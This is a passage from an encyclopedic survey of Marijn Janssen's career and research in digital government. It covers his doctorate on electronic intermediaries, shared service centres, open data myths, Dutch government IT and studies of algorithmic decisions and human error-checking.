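# Marijn Janssen: Career and Research in Digital Government

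## Career at Delft and doctoral research on electronic intermediaries

Marijn Janssen is professor of ICT and Governance at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. He studies how organisations with no common boss can use information technology to work together. Most of his work is in digital government, which older texts call e-government. The term refers to both the use of information technology in public administration and the academic field that studies it. Examples of the practice include a tax office accepting returns online and a city passing a change of address on to every agency that needs to know.

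ICT governance determines who makes decisions about information and communication technology, who is accountable for it, and what rules apply. It covers questions such as which ministry pays to repair a faulty payroll system and who may change a data format that other agencies depend on. In 2019, a parliamentary investigation into the Dutch government's ICT problems found that skills were too fragmented and central control over the major themes was too weak. According to TU Delft's *Marijn Janssen op computerweekly.com over oplossen van ICT problemen* (2019), Janssen thought the government was also not critical enough.

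### Posts at Delft and elsewhere

Janssen defended his doctorate at Delft on 17 September 2001, with Henk Sol as his promotor, or supervising professor (Aarts, Dirken and colleagues, 2002, *A Century of Doctorates at Delft*). Sol was then dean of the Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management, and his own 1982 dissertation was about simulation in the development of information systems. He went on to supervise 86 doctorates, according to solinfo.nl's *Curriculum Vitae*. He and Janssen had written together since at least 1997, the year of their first joint paper in solinfo.nl's *Publications*.

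Janssen's later Delft posts are in the same faculty. An undated biography, IRMA's *Marijn Janssen*, lists him as associate professor in the Information and Communication Technology (ICT) section and director of a master's programme in systems engineering and policy analysis. By about 2016 he held the chair of ICT and Governance and headed the ICT section, according to TU Delft's *Marijn Janssen*, which also lists him as programme chair of a conference held that year. He now heads the Engineering Systems and Services department, according to a biography on AMiner, a database of researchers, that dates from 2022 at the earliest. The Org's *Marijn Janssen* puts the department at roughly 200 scholars.

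He also has visiting posts abroad. The title slide of his 12 December 2019 talk, *Interoperability and public sector innovation* (Janssen, 2019), lists his affiliations as Delft and KU Leuven in Belgium. The AMS Institute, an Amsterdam institute for research on cities, lists him as honorary visiting professor at Leuven, Bradford University in England and Universiti Teknologi MARA in Malaysia.

Counts of Janssen's publications and citations vary by source. The AMS Institute credits him with more than 600 refereed publications, over 50,000 citations and an h-index of 92 on Google Scholar. An h-index of 92 means that 92 of his papers have at least 92 citations each. These figures are undated, but they are the highest in his published biographies and probably the newest. Exaly's *Marijn Fwha Janssen* (2024), dated 1 February 2024, gives much lower figures of 375 papers, 15,407 citations and an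 h-index of 56. Much of the gap is probably because Google Scholar includes conference papers, reports and theses that narrower databases leave out. Citation figures measure how often other authors refer to his work, including when they dispute it.

### The dispute over middlemen

Janssen's dissertation was about trade between firms rather than about government. It dealt with the prediction, popular when he started, that the internet would put middlemen out of business.

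*Intermediaries in E-Commerce* (Singh, 2010) traces the reasoning to the economist Ronald Coase. A purchase costs more than its price, because the buyer has to find a seller, compare offers, agree on terms and make sure the goods arrive. Economists call these transaction costs. Brokers and wholesalers make money by reducing them. If digital technology lowers these costs for everyone, buyers and sellers will have little need for a broker and will deal directly, an outcome that was called disintermediation.

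Bailey and Bakos (1997), in *An Exploratory Study of the Emerging Role of Electronic Intermediaries*, studied thirteen firms engaged in electronic commerce and found that intermediaries did not necessarily disappear from markets. New roles were emerging for them, such as bundling supply or demand, matching suppliers with customers, providing trust and supplying market information. Thirteen exploratory cases cannot show how common this was, but they are enough to refute the idea that cheaper transactions always eliminate intermediaries.

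In *Designing Electronic Intermediaries*, Janssen concluded from the literature that whether an intermediary adds value depends on the situation and on the strategies of the firms around it, so a general forecast is of little use to any of them. He also found the published lists of roles too abstract. A freight broker told that its role is "matching" still does not know whether to run an auction, negotiate load by load or publish a list of lorries, or what either side would gain. He therefore set out to build a method that firms in a particular network could use to work out what an intermediary might do for them.

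Janssen defined an electronic intermediary as an independent organisation that uses ICT to help buyers and sellers coordinate their activities. In his view, designing one mostly means designing coordination mechanisms, which are the rules or procedures, such as a negotiation or a matching scheme, that fit together the actions of independent parties. He divided trade into three phases: information, in which the parties look for each other; negotiation, in which they agree on terms; and settlement, in which they deliver, invoice and pay. Earlier intermediaries had mainly worked in the settlement phase, using Electronic Data Interchange (EDI) to pass structured messages between firms' computers. The internet made it possible for them to work in the other two phases as well.

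In a distributive negotiation, the parties bargain over one quantity, usually price, and whatever one gains the other loses. An integrative negotiation covers several attributes, so a buyer who cares about the delivery date and a seller who cares about the price may both do better by trading one against the other. Software can search for such combinations.

### From two freight cases to a model

Janssen began with two cases in the transport industry. The Electronic Services Center, which was already running, was a neutral hub that handled large flows of information between organisations in the settlement phase. Intermodel Explorer was a planned internet service for the information phase that would help shippers find intermodal routes (those that combine, say, barge and lorry). He found no case of an intermediary in the negotiation phase at that time, so the first round of fieldwork did not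 cover it.

He sorted the difficulties he met into two groups. The first concerned coordination: who shares which information and who may see it, whether control is central or rests with the parties, how competitors can use the same service, how supply meets demand, and when the parties need someone they all trust. The second concerned managing change, and included complexity, the difficulty of valuing the service, unequal power, resistance, and the intermediary's own strategic behaviour. He built his method mainly for the first group but insisted that the second was no less important.

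The basic technique was dynamic modelling, which Sol's group already used and which is the subject of a 1996 paper by Sol and a colleague on solinfo.nl. The analyst first builds a computer model of the present situation, the "as is" model, and experiments with it. The analyst then builds and runs one or more "to be" models, each of a possible alternative, compares the results with the present and picks the best. The versions that researchers had made for EDI could test a proposed solution but did not help analysts find one, and they had no good way to represent firms that bargain.

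Janssen addressed the bargaining problem by modelling every organisation as an autonomous agent, a piece of software that receives messages, acts on them by its own rules and sends messages back. Factories can be modelled as a single process because one management runs them. A model with one agent per firm reflects the lack of such management in a network of buyers, sellers and carriers. It also lets the analyst add or remove a firm without rewriting the rest.

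Each agent had three parts. The control part handled messages and allocated tasks to the agent's limited resources. The role part held the tasks and decisions of a buyer, a seller or an intermediary. The visualisation part showed an animation and performance indicators on screen. The program was a discrete-event simulation, in which the clock jumps from one event to the next, such as an order arriving or a clerk finishing a form. It simulated only the time that ordinary tasks took, but ran real negotiation software for trading, so that the bargaining rule, rather than the modeller's guess, determined the outcome of a deal. Janssen called this emulation. He wrote the tool in Java, with a simulation library called Silk, and supplied common roles as ready-made building blocks.

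Parts of the doctoral research appeared before the defence. In *Evaluating the role of intermediaries in the electronic value chain*, Janssen and Sol (2000) proposed three steps for firms considering a new business model: visualise the present and the alternatives, simulate them to estimate the added value, and then play them through as a game to give people some experience of them. Janssen, Verbraeck and Sol (2000) covered the agent-based side in *Agent-based simulation for evaluating intermediation roles in electronic commerce*, a paper for a May 2000 workshop in Passau, Germany. Alexander Verbraeck worked in Delft's systems engineering group.

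To help firms find alternatives in the first place, Janssen wrote five design guidelines:

1. Capture information once, at its source, and reuse it everywhere else. An analyst can also use this rule to diagnose the present situation, since every place where staff retype an order is a candidate for improvement.
2. Go through all intermediary roles and all three trading phases explicitly, but then concentrate the design on a few of them.
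3. Use stored profiles and order templates to adapt the service to each buyer and seller.
4. Exchange information to support the parties and not to control them, and keep sensitive information confidential. An intermediary can do this by passing on only the result of a calculation, with no reference to whose data went into it.
5. Make matching mechanisms that people can understand, that take little of their time, and that respect the interests of both sides.

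The fourth guideline partly explains why an intermediary might remain useful even when companies can easily communicate directly. Two competitors can send each other their capacity figures over the internet, but neither wants to. A third party that sees both sets of figures and reveals neither offers a service that a faster connection does not replace.

### Tulip Computers and LogiGo.com

Janssen tested the method at two companies. LogiGo.com was a start-up that wanted to bring shippers and carriers together. Tulip Computers, which he used to test the method outside transport, was an established business that was keen to become a dotcom.

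The models produced four main alternatives for Tulip, and the company rejected three. It decided against auctioning surplus computers because this would take too much effort and involve it in the physical side of the trade, which it wanted to avoid. It also decided against bypassing its distributor, the purest form of disintermediation, because it expected conflict with its existing sales channel, more physical work, and a great many orders to process itself. The third was a contracting scenario, which both Tulip and Ingram Micro, a computer wholesaler, rejected because they feared disputes over the use of production capacity.

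Tulip accepted a scenario of dealer support and negotiation. The scenario showed quantitative advantages in the simulation, caused no channel conflict, and left room for deals that were better for both sides.

The second refusal bears directly on the dispute over middlemen. Without the distributor, somebody would still have had to handle the goods and the orders, and Tulip did not want to do it. Janssen concluded that writers who predicted the end of intermediaries had overlooked how much work coordination involves. The case is fairly good evidence for an established firm but weaker evidence for the market as a whole, because a newcomer that sells directly from the start has no dealers and so faces no channel conflict.

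Tulip's reasons also point to a limit of the method. Fear of a quarrel with a distributor, or of a fight over capacity, has at least as much to do with power and strategy as with the flow of messages. Such fears are largely change-management issues, which Janssen had not mainly designed his tool to address. The simulation could quantify the alternatives, but its results alone were not enough to choose between them. Janssen seems to have recognised this, since he recommended investigating whether agents could also represent organisations' goals and political considerations.

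LogiGo.com yielded smaller findings. Shippers and carriers preferred a private marketplace to a public one. Large firms stood to gain more by connecting their own information systems to LogiGo.com than by using it through a web browser. People still had to handle unsupported messages by hand.

### How well did the method work?

Janssen aimed only to make it plausible that using the method was better than not using it, and he did so by collecting opinions.

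First he held structured interviews with people who had taken part in the design work at the two companies. Interviewees at both companies said the method had helped them understand their situation and make decisions, though their involvement in the project probably made them somewhat more favorable.

The other instrument was a pair of group sessions with people who had not taken part. They drew up criteria and scored them, were shown how the method had been applied to one of the test cases, and scored them again. Janssen compared the two sets of scores with a Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which suits small groups and ratings. For example, if ten people score a criterion before and after and every score changes, the analyst ranks the changes from 1 (smallest) to 10 (largest), ignoring direction, and adds up the ranks of the increases. All ten ranks total 55, so if the demonstration made no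 difference, the ranks of the increases should total about half of that, 27.5. A total of 50 would be hard to explain by chance. In Janssen's sessions, scores rose significantly on most of the criteria.

This is decent evidence that a walkthrough left outsiders with a better opinion of the method. A before-and-after design without a control group cannot show whether firms that use the method make better choices. Perhaps a walkthrough of any competent method would have raised the scores. Janssen had nothing to compare his own with, because he had found no other support environment of the kind.

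The building blocks were meant to make models quick to assemble, but Janssen reported that the work took more effort than he had expected. Each company needed its own variables, which required longer messages and new code to process them. He warned that the building blocks might be less useful than he had hoped. The prototype also let only one person interact with it at a time, although it dealt with bargaining between several parties. Participants saw little point in running simulations in a web browser if they could not communicate with each other or get help in understanding the models.

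Others at Delft kept working on intermediaries. In *Designing for acceptance*, a doctoral thesis in the same faculty, Fielt (2006) studied how the design of the exchange affects whether people accept an electronic intermediary. Janssen returned to the subject in a 2009 article, *Electronic Intermediaries Managing and Orchestrating Organizational Networks Using E-Services*, by which time the term "orchestrating" was in use. Service orchestration means combining the activities of separate organisations into one working service. By about 2016, TU Delft gave it as the focus of his research, now in networks that mix public bodies with private firms. He and Sol also kept writing together, and in 2014 they published a paper with A. J. Knol on managing shared services, in which several public bodies rely on one unit for work that each used to do itself.

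## Shared services and open data in government

Like the shippers and carriers in Janssen's dissertation, Dutch courts needed to exchange information, but none had authority over the others. When personal computers arrived in the early 1990s, the courts began hiring their own IT staff. In some of the larger courts, judges and public prosecutors, who were used to fighting each other, developed their own systems. This left the courts with a jumble of hardware, operating systems and communication protocols.

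In *An Analysis of a Shared Services Centre in E-government* (2004), Janssen and René Wagenaar, a colleague in the same Delft faculty, described how the courts dealt with this. They returned to the argument about transaction costs that had started the dispute over middlemen, using it to help explain when a public body should run its own computers and when it should leave them to someone else.

### Sharing, outsourcing and centralising

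A shared service centre provides a service, such as IT or payroll, to several public bodies. For payroll, the centre builds and maintains the system. Staff at each body enter new employees and changes in pay, and the system then pays the wages. Building the system costs a lot but adding another client costs little, so the cost per client falls as more bodies join. The centre's staff can also use what they learn on one system when they build the next.

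Outsourcing means paying an outside company to run a function for a certain period. Researchers had mostly studied it as a relationship between one client and one or more suppliers, whereas a shared service centre is one supplier with many clients. Janssen and Wagenaar still classed such centres as a kind of outsourcing, while Knol and Sol (2011), in *Sourcing with Shared Service Centres*, called them in-house sourcing. How much control the clients have probably matters more than the label. The courts that Janssen and Wagenaar studied could not easily have switched to another supplier, but most interviewees did not see this as a major problem, because a judge and a prosecutor sat on the centre's supervisory board alongside members from the Ministry of Justice.

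Shared service centres and plain centralisation both put the work in one place, but under plain centralisation head office decides what everybody gets. According to the University of Twente's *Shared services to preserve the autonomy of municipalities facing demographic decline* (2017), the local divisions in a shared service centre choose which services the centre offers and set the specifications, which lets them keep their autonomy.

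Governments do not always work this way. Tammel (2017), in *Creating Shared Service Centers for Public Sector Accounting*, studied three centres in Estonia. The planners designed all three to be compulsory and meant to introduce each in one go. They avoided involving future clients at the start because doing so could have slowed the process and reduced the project's scope. "In democracies you don't build pyramids," one interviewee told Tammel. A shared service centre that begins like this is close to plain centralisation.

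### What did the courts get?

Janssen and Wagenaar read reports and interviewed twelve people between April and June 2003, including judges, prosecutors, administrative staff and employees of the centre. They started from an existing list of strategic, political, technical and economic motives for outsourcing and revised it during the study. They chose the courts partly because the centre was already mature, whereas studies of outsourcing had often looked only at the "honeymoon period" just after the parties signed.

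By the end of the 1990s, the centre ran all 22 of the courts' large information systems. The table compares the main motives with what Janssen and Wagenaar found.

| Motive | Outcome at the courts |
|---|---|
| More time for core work | Met. The centre took over chores such as preparing systems for the year 2000. |
| Clearer IT costs | Met. Courts paid for the services they used. |
| Better expertise | Met. Staff used their experience with a workflow system for criminal law to build others for civil and administrative law. |
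| Better security | Met. A single network and policy replaced a mixture of local ones. |
| Lower running costs | Plausible. Interviewees pointed to a smaller total staff, but there were no figures to compare. |
| Lower development costs | Unclear. Courts could still start their own projects, and some projects failed. |
| Quicker response to new needs | Not met. Interviewees found the process for requesting services slow and cumbersome. |

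Janssen and Wagenaar could not confirm that the centre saved money, the motive that politicians usually put first. Nobody knew what the courts would have spent without it. Some court representatives thought the centre expensive, though most of them expected that they would have paid more without it.

The centre also needed more than ten years to win the trust of judges and prosecutors, who feared that sharing a service meant sharing information that the other side could misuse. It moved gradually, and when it took over the courts' IT staff, for example, it left most of them at their old desks, so their colleagues felt that the IT department was still theirs. The centre also had to show that it was reliable. A failure could stop work at the courts or even lead to the early release of prisoners, so the centre kept duplicate systems and an emergency network.

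In *Motives for establishing shared service centers in public administrations* (2006), Janssen and Anton Joha questioned the premise that a service one department provides can be extended to others with little effort. They concluded, as quoted by Tammel, that "the true economic benefits are far from obvious". The same words appear in the 2004 paper, as do other passages that later writers quote from the 2006 article. The two publications therefore probably rest on the same case and are not independent findings.

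Other researchers have come to similar conclusions. For *Only for the money?* (2012), Paagman interviewed sixteen experts on shared services in the Dutch and New Zealand governments and found them sceptical about savings, even though cost reduction was a major motive in the literature. Tammel found no hard evidence in the literature that public shared service centres reduce costs, and noted that the promised savings are not always based on actual calculations.

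The main counterexample is P-Direkt, which provides payroll and personnel services to the Dutch ministries. It claimed to have saved €102 million in 2008 and was aiming for €280 million. Knol and Sol took these figures from P-Direkt's website and also reported that its first implementation failed in 2005. The claim may be right, but it depends on an estimate of what the ministries would otherwise have spent, and Janssen and Wagenaar could not get such an estimate for the courts.

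Knol and Sol's own eleven interviews, at three other Dutch centres, suggest some reasons why savings can be lost. Ministry employees kept arranging their own telephone contracts although this was the centre's job, so the government paid for the work twice. Clients also began to expect more once a colleague became a supplier. One civil servant compared this to being easily satisfied with a cake that a girlfriend bakes but expecting more from a bakery.

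### From sharing services to orchestrating them

The courts' centre also did some service orchestration, using software to coordinate the order of work across organisations that stayed separate. The shared services included scanning the documents that pass from the police to the courts in a criminal case. Once a court scheduled a trial, the software generated the summons, printed it and sent it by post. It also alerted staff to approaching legal deadlines. Each court could adapt the documents, for instance by adding its own wording or logo, and judges and prosecutors could keep different data formats.

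Janssen and Estevez extended this idea to people outside government in *Lean government and platform-based governance* (2013). They presented "lean government" as a response to earlier approaches such as electronic government. It aims to make the public sector less complex by simplifying its structures and processes, and to encourage innovation by involving others. George James Consulting's *Lean Government re-visited* (2023) quotes their description of it as "a smaller government that makes use of existing capabilities in the society".

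Government provides a platform, which is a shared base of data, software and rules that others can build on. It also keeps the orchestrating role, which includes bringing parties together, coordinating the flow of information and monitoring what happens. It leaves much of the invention and some of the services to businesses, citizens and other public bodies. Janssen and Estevez recommended experiments and gradual improvement based on what users need, rather than one large design.

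*Lean Government*, a paper Janssen co-wrote with Nitesh Bharosa, de Winne and others, is about the reports that companies have to send to government. The researchers studied reporting in XBRL, a standard computer-readable format, and identified eight critical success factors for the change to it. Bharosa, the lead author, was also at Delft and later worked with Janssen on encryption.

A smaller role for government also means less control. In *Government as a platform, orchestration, and public value creation*, Cordella and Paletti (2019) accepted that platforms can make services more efficient but objected that citizens also want other things, such as fairness, safety and privacy. They gave the example of open medical data, which universities and start-ups could use to develop treatments, but which insurers could use to discriminate against certain people if the government anonymises it badly.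 From a study of Italy's platform plan for 2017 to 2019, they concluded that a platform can help government deliver what the public values, but can get in the way if it is badly orchestrated. Cordella and Paletti qualify Janssen and Estevez's argument more than they contradict it, since both pairs see government as the orchestrator, but they make that job look much harder.

This line of research began with coordination mechanisms, but Gong points out in *Platform-based coordination for cross-agency collaboration in public service production* that little is known about how platforms change the ways agencies coordinate. Gong notes that studies of public platforms, including the 2013 article, mostly deal with benefits or adoption strategies.

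### Open data and its barriers

Governments give up more control with open data than with shared services, because they do not know who the other parties are. In *Benefits, Adoption Barriers and Myths of Open Data and Open Government* (2012), Janssen, Yannis Charalabidis and Anneke Zuiderwijk defined open data as non-confidential data, free of privacy restrictions, that is paid for with public money and that anyone may use or distribute without restriction. Open government data is the part that public bodies publish. The three researchers studied why so many public organisations were reluctant to publish data when the expected benefits were so large.

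They began with the literature, held a group session with nine participants in June 2011, and then interviewed fourteen people. The interviewees included managers, administrative staff and data users from organisations such as the Ministry of the Interior, the city of The Hague and Hack de Overheid ("hack the government"). The researchers confronted them with the benefits and barriers collected so far to see how they would argue.

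All the interviewees saw potential benefits. They considered the political and social ones, including transparency, accountability and trust in government, the most important. The economic benefits included growth and new products. Operationally, agencies would not need to collect the same data twice, and outsiders could spot mistakes.

The list of barriers was longer. Some affected the organisations that hold the data. They avoided risks, had no money for publishing, or earned income from selling data. One interviewee said that agencies put only fairly safe data on "the large pile", and that some even hoped nobody would find it. Other barriers affected users, who might not find the right data, might not understand it, or might lack the time and statistical knowledge to use it. Legal restrictions, poor data quality and missing technical standards could hinder both groups.

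Senior interviewees tended to talk about the benefits of open data, while those who had to make it work had a much more nuanced view. Janssen and colleagues summarized the gap between these views as five "myths", beliefs without evidence that were often central to policy.

### The five myths

Janssen and colleagues argued that data has little value until somebody uses it, contrary to the most basic myth, that publishing data automatically yields benefits. A government that counts publication as success has no reason to help users, and publishing more data can make the useful data harder to find. Some agencies had put already public data, such as addresses, on central portals. The researchers wanted governments to also provide tools for finding, analysing and visualising data.

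Another myth is that governments should publish all information without restriction. Privacy law prohibits publishing some of it, and other laws forbid agencies to use data for a purpose other than the one they collected it for. Publication also costs money, which is hard to justify if nobody benefits, and agencies that rely on fees for data would lose income. Even lawful and accurate data can mislead. The interviewees mentioned data on secondary schools, which was supposed to show how good the schools were but showed only how they scored on things that are easy to measure. A warning label would not solve this, since journalists and readers interpret the data.

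Many policy-makers also believed that they could simply put the data online, an attitude one interviewee described as "just drop the data". But raw data often needs checking and processing first, and people cannot search for it without metadata, the information about who published a data set, when, and on what subject. Governments had little incentive to do this work because they measured success by the number of data sets they had opened, while users wanted answers to their questions.

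Not everyone has the skills to make use of open data. A simple app may be enough for simple data, but judging whether one thing causes another requires statistics and a good understanding of how the data were produced. One interviewee said that use was limited to "the happy few" who had the education and the time. Open data could therefore widen the gap between those who can use digital information and those who cannot, although visualisation and guidance would help.

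The last and most ambitious myth is that open data will result in open government. It assumes that people can find the right data and will interpret it the same way, but two competent analysts may draw opposite conclusions from it. It also ignores the need for officials to hear what the public makes of the data and respond, and the interviewees saw few arrangements for this. One complained that politicians push for publication and then object to the questions that follow. Openness may also reduce trust, since published data can reveal that an important decision rested on poor figures, and city council minutes may shock readers.

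Fourteen interviews and a group session in one country can show that a barrier exists, but not how common it is or how much it matters. The case against the fifth myth, that open data will lead to open government, relies more on theory than the cases against the other myths. Janssen and colleagues drew on systems theory for the need for feedback, and on institutional theory for the expectation that organisations use new technology to reinforce what they already do. Their interviews fit both theories, but they did not follow any government over time to see whether it became more open. They said that transparency may improve accountability and trust, and only sometimes has the opposite effect. They had good reason to reject the claim that open data will always lead to open government, but how often it does remained unknown, and they noted that nobody had suitable measures of success.

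Another criticism is that the study contains some of the optimism it criticizes. *What if?*, a short commentary on the philosophical basis of open government discourse, finds a "promise of access" in efforts to identify and remove the barriers that keep open data from meeting expectations, and cites the 2012 paper as an example. This seems fair for most of the barriers, since a list of obstacles does suggest that open data will succeed once they are removed. It is less fair for the fifth myth, where Janssen and colleagues say that government itself would have to change considerably and give up some control.

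### Stability and risk in Dutch government IT

Janssen made a related argument to a wider audience in 2019 and 2020, during the parliamentary inquiry into the Dutch government's IT. The inquiry was the fifteenth since 2000, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch government must sort IT mess as priority*. More than half of the tax administration's systems were obsolete. Its VAT system, which dated from 1982, ran without major trouble but no longer allowed changes to the tax rates.

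The VAT system illustrates a conflict Janssen described in Computer Weekly's *Sorting out the Dutch government’s IT mess*. He said that government wants to be stable and robust, while innovation means trying something that may fail, learning from it and moving on. He called the two "diametrically opposed" and said that government needs both. He did not think the inquiry could find one solution, because each use of IT requires different considerations. He wanted officials to know enough to judge for themselves. He warned that those who know too little are easily taken in by lobbyists and may overlook a small company that has a better product but no lobbyist. He suggested hiring students with up-to-date technical knowledge and teaching them how government works.

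His more concrete proposal was a secure, shared infrastructure on which agencies could exchange data and run applications. They could then concentrate on problems such as debt relief instead of repeatedly working out how to identify citizens or communicate with them safely. Daan Rijsenbrij, a retired professor of information technology, illustrated the waste with four large Dutch agencies that pay out money to citizens. Each separately checks who a person is, decides what that person is entitled to and makes the payment. The proposal partly resolves the conflict between stability and risk, since agencies can experiment with a new application if the infrastructure underneath it is dependable.

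Sometimes, though, the underlying infrastructure has to change as well. Janssen, Ini Kong and Bharosa have studied one such case, the move of the Dutch government's public key infrastructure to quantum-safe encryption. A public key infrastructure is the system of keys and digital certificates that computers use to verify each other's identity and protect what they send. Quantum-safe methods are meant to withstand quantum computers powerful enough to break the methods that such systems have traditionally used. The move is difficult partly because agencies have to coordinate it. If one agency switches alone, other agencies' systems may be unable to read its certificates, but if every agency waits for the others, the move will not happen.

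## Algorithms and AI in public decisions

Agencies that exchange data can also feed it to an algorithm, which may decide who gets a permit or a benefit, or advise the official who decides. Janssen has written about such systems since at least 2016. Across his articles, he argues that nobody can judge an algorithm by its code alone, because the results also depend on the data, people and institutions around it. Public bodies therefore have to agree on who answers for what. They cannot rely only on an official to check the algorithm's advice, because people miss mistakes even when they can see the reasons for the advice. The public may also reject a decision even if it is explained well. Accountability therefore needs institutions as well as software, and the institutions have to change along with the technology.

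### Judging an algorithm in its surroundings

Janssen and George Kuk wrote *The challenges and limits of big data algorithms in technocratic governance* (2016) as an editorial for Government Information Quarterly (GIQ), a leading journal of digital government research. They pointed out that algorithms seldom operate on their own. People and other systems capture the data, process it and use the result, and bias can enter along the way. For example, if police officers mostly patrol one district, an algorithm trained on their records will find most of its suspects there, even if its programmers never intended this.

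Janssen and Kuk criticised what they called technocratic governance, the assumption that complex social problems can be broken into neat parts and solved by algorithms. Under this assumption, "political realities play no role", according to a quotation in UBC Wiki's *Janssen, M., & Kuk, G. (2016)*, Elizabeth Moyer's annotation for a university course. They wanted users to help experts design algorithms. They expected little from publishing an algorithm, since openness does not necessarily improve understanding and the system keeps changing with its data, its staff and the government's priorities.

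Moyer found the study rather shallow and its information not new. An editorial of this kind offers little evidence, but a case from the American courts supports its main claim. Judges there receive a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The system does not use race, so anyone who read the list of inputs might have thought it neutral, but other variables brought the bias back in. Larson and colleagues found in 2016 that it rated black defendants as higher risks, as de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen recount in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* (2022).

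The same case also limits the claim, because outsiders could find the disparity from the algorithm's scores even though the algorithm was a company secret. Investigators can sometimes detect a bias from the results alone, but they need to know about the data and the judges to work out its cause and what to do about it.

### Who answers for the data?

Data governance means assigning responsibility for the quality, sharing and use of data within and between organisations. In *Data governance* (2020), Janssen, the Delft researcher Paul Brous and other colleagues extended it to algorithms and to the whole period from collecting data to destroying it. One of these colleagues was Elsa Estevez, with whom Janssen had written about lean government.

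When a decision goes wrong, each party has an excuse. The organisation that supplied the data can say that no data set is completely correct, and may even have put this in the agreement. The organisation that runs the algorithm can blame the data, and a third party may have built the algorithm. Janssen and colleagues wanted these parties to settle their responsibilities in advance.

To do this, they proposed that one organisation manage each important set of data, in what the European Commission calls a base registry, and that others reuse it. A data steward looks after the data's quality and security on behalf of everyone else. The organisations that exchange data sign up to a common framework that sets standards, contracts and access rights, and includes ways to audit members and enforce the rules.

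Two of the thirteen detailed principles resemble guidelines from Janssen's dissertation. One is to collect data at the source. The other, "need to know", is to share an answer instead of a file. For example, an office checking whether someone may vote should learn only whether she is at least 18, not her age.

Suppose, for example, that Anna applies to her city for a housing benefit. An algorithm the city bought from a software company takes her income from the tax office and the members of her household from the population register. Her adult son has moved out, but the register still lists him at her address. The algorithm adds his wages to hers and recommends a refusal, and a caseworker signs it.

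A sharing agreement of the kind Janssen and colleagues had in mind could make the register's steward answer for the household record, the tax office for the income figures, and the software company for whether the program applies the rules correctly. The city would answer for the decision, for checking the algorithm's results and for hearing Anna's appeal. Other principles might have prevented the mistake or limited the damage:

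- Anna receives a message whenever the register shares data about her, so she can spot her son's name before the city decides.
- The city reports the error to the steward, who corrects it for every other agency as well.
- If refusals suddenly rise, the city looks for the reason and compares a sample with decisions made by hand.
- The city offers a reward to people who find errors, as software companies do for bugs.

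But the principles sometimes conflict. Under "need to know", the tax office would tell the caseworker only that the household earns too much. This protects the family's privacy, but the caseworker can't see whose wages were counted. Janssen and his co-authors also wanted organisations that spot an error to wait for the steward's response before using the data. They set no deadline for that response, so Anna could be left waiting for her money.

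They recognised a related conflict between protecting data and making it useful, and warned that too much governance causes overhead while too little leaves risks uncontrolled. They also said there were hardly any good examples of organisations that had adopted such principles successfully. The framework clarifies whom Anna should ask for a correction, but a trial would be needed to show whether she would get one sooner.

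### Can people catch a wrong suggestion?

Governments often say that a human makes the final decision. In Anna's case, this safeguard depends on the caseworker noticing that something is wrong. *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020) tested this kind of checking in an experiment. Janssen's co-authors were his Delft colleagues Martijn Hartog, Ricardo Matheus and Aaron Ding, and Kuk, by then at Nottingham Trent University in England. Matheus had already worked with Janssen on open data in smart cities and on designing transparent government systems.

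The participants decided whether to grant or refuse asylum requests and residence permits in cases modelled on those of the Dutch immigration service. They received instructions and the relevant law, and worked under three conditions:

1. With no algorithm, they had only the case and an explanation of how to decide.
2. With business rules, which are explicit "if this, then that" instructions written by people, they saw a suggestion and could look up the rules and data behind it.
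3. With machine learning, which finds patterns in earlier decisions, they saw a suggestion and an estimate of how certain it was, but no reasons.

The researchers made half of the suggestions wrong, in equal numbers for both algorithms. They did this by training the algorithms partly on skewed data, feeding in incorrect information, and including exceptions that the rules did not cover. The participants did not know how often the advice would be wrong and got no feedback as they went along.

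The researchers could not find enough officials at the immigration service, so most participants were master's students preparing for work in government. "Experienced" participants were those who had applied for a Dutch residence permit or visa themselves, such as international students. The table gives the average number of correct decisions out of 30.

| Participants | No algorithm | Machine learning | Business rules |
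|---|---|---|---|
| Not experienced | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Experienced | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Accuracy rose from 77% without an algorithm to 82% with machine learning and 86% with business rules. Scores also varied less among people who had help from an algorithm. Janssen and colleagues concluded that algorithms improve decisions, that transparent ones improve them more, and that even experienced people miss mistakes.

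The article's title is more dramatic than its results. Anyone who followed every suggestion would have got 15 cases right, so the participants clearly did not follow the suggestions blindly. It is odd that the advice helped at all, because advice that is wrong half the time is about as useful as a coin toss for a yes-or-no decision. The improvement probably came from something else, such as being able to look up the rules or rechecking a case when the suggestion seemed wrong. The published averages do not separate cases with good advice from cases with bad advice, so they do not show whether this explanation is right.

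Experience had a larger effect than the algorithms. Experienced participants scored three or four cases higher under every condition, and those with no help (25.20) did better than inexperienced ones with business rules (24.33). The researchers wrote that explainable AI "combined with experience" helps people detect errors, but they found no evidence that the combination adds anything beyond the two separate effects (p = 0.868, where the usual threshold is below 0.05).

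The evidence that explanations help is weaker. The published analysis tests the three conditions together. A comparison of only business rules and machine learning gives a p-value of about 0.03, or about 0.09 after a standard correction for three comparisons. This calculation uses the published variances and treats all scores as independent. The two conditions also differed in more than their openness, since only machine learning came with an estimate of certainty. The experiment did not include any methods that try to explain a machine-learning model after the fact.

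Other limits make it hard to apply the results to real offices. Filling in a visa application does not give someone the experience of judging many of them. The researchers tried the experiment with a few civil servants and saw no reason to think that they differed from the other participants, but the group was too small to prove it. The experiment used only cases with an undisputed answer, and participants could not ask for more information. Several people quit because it took too long or they disliked having to choose. If those who found the cases hardest were more likely to leave, the scores are too high.

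Janssen and colleagues advised public bodies that use business rules not to rush into machine learning. They also recommended training officials and having more than one person check a decision.

Research by others suggests that officials may instead ignore good advice. *AI-augmented government transformation* (Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen, 2025) reports that Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found in 2023 that public servants followed an AI system's suggestion only when it matched what they already thought best. Such officials would reject many bad suggestions, but an algorithm could not correct their mistakes. This result fits the high scores in Janssen's experiment better than the idea that algorithms blind decision-makers does.

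In *Explainability pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) warned that AI explanations can have harmful effects even when nobody means to deceive. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) argued that what makes an explanation good depends on who needs it and for what. Their argument agrees with Janssen's caution, but it is not another test of whether officials catch errors.

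### Why a good explanation may not persuade

Explainable AI usually means methods that give people reasons for an algorithm's output. In a 2022 article, Janssen and his Delft colleagues Hans de Bruijn and Martijn Warnier considered how the public reacts to such explanations and how much insight they provide.

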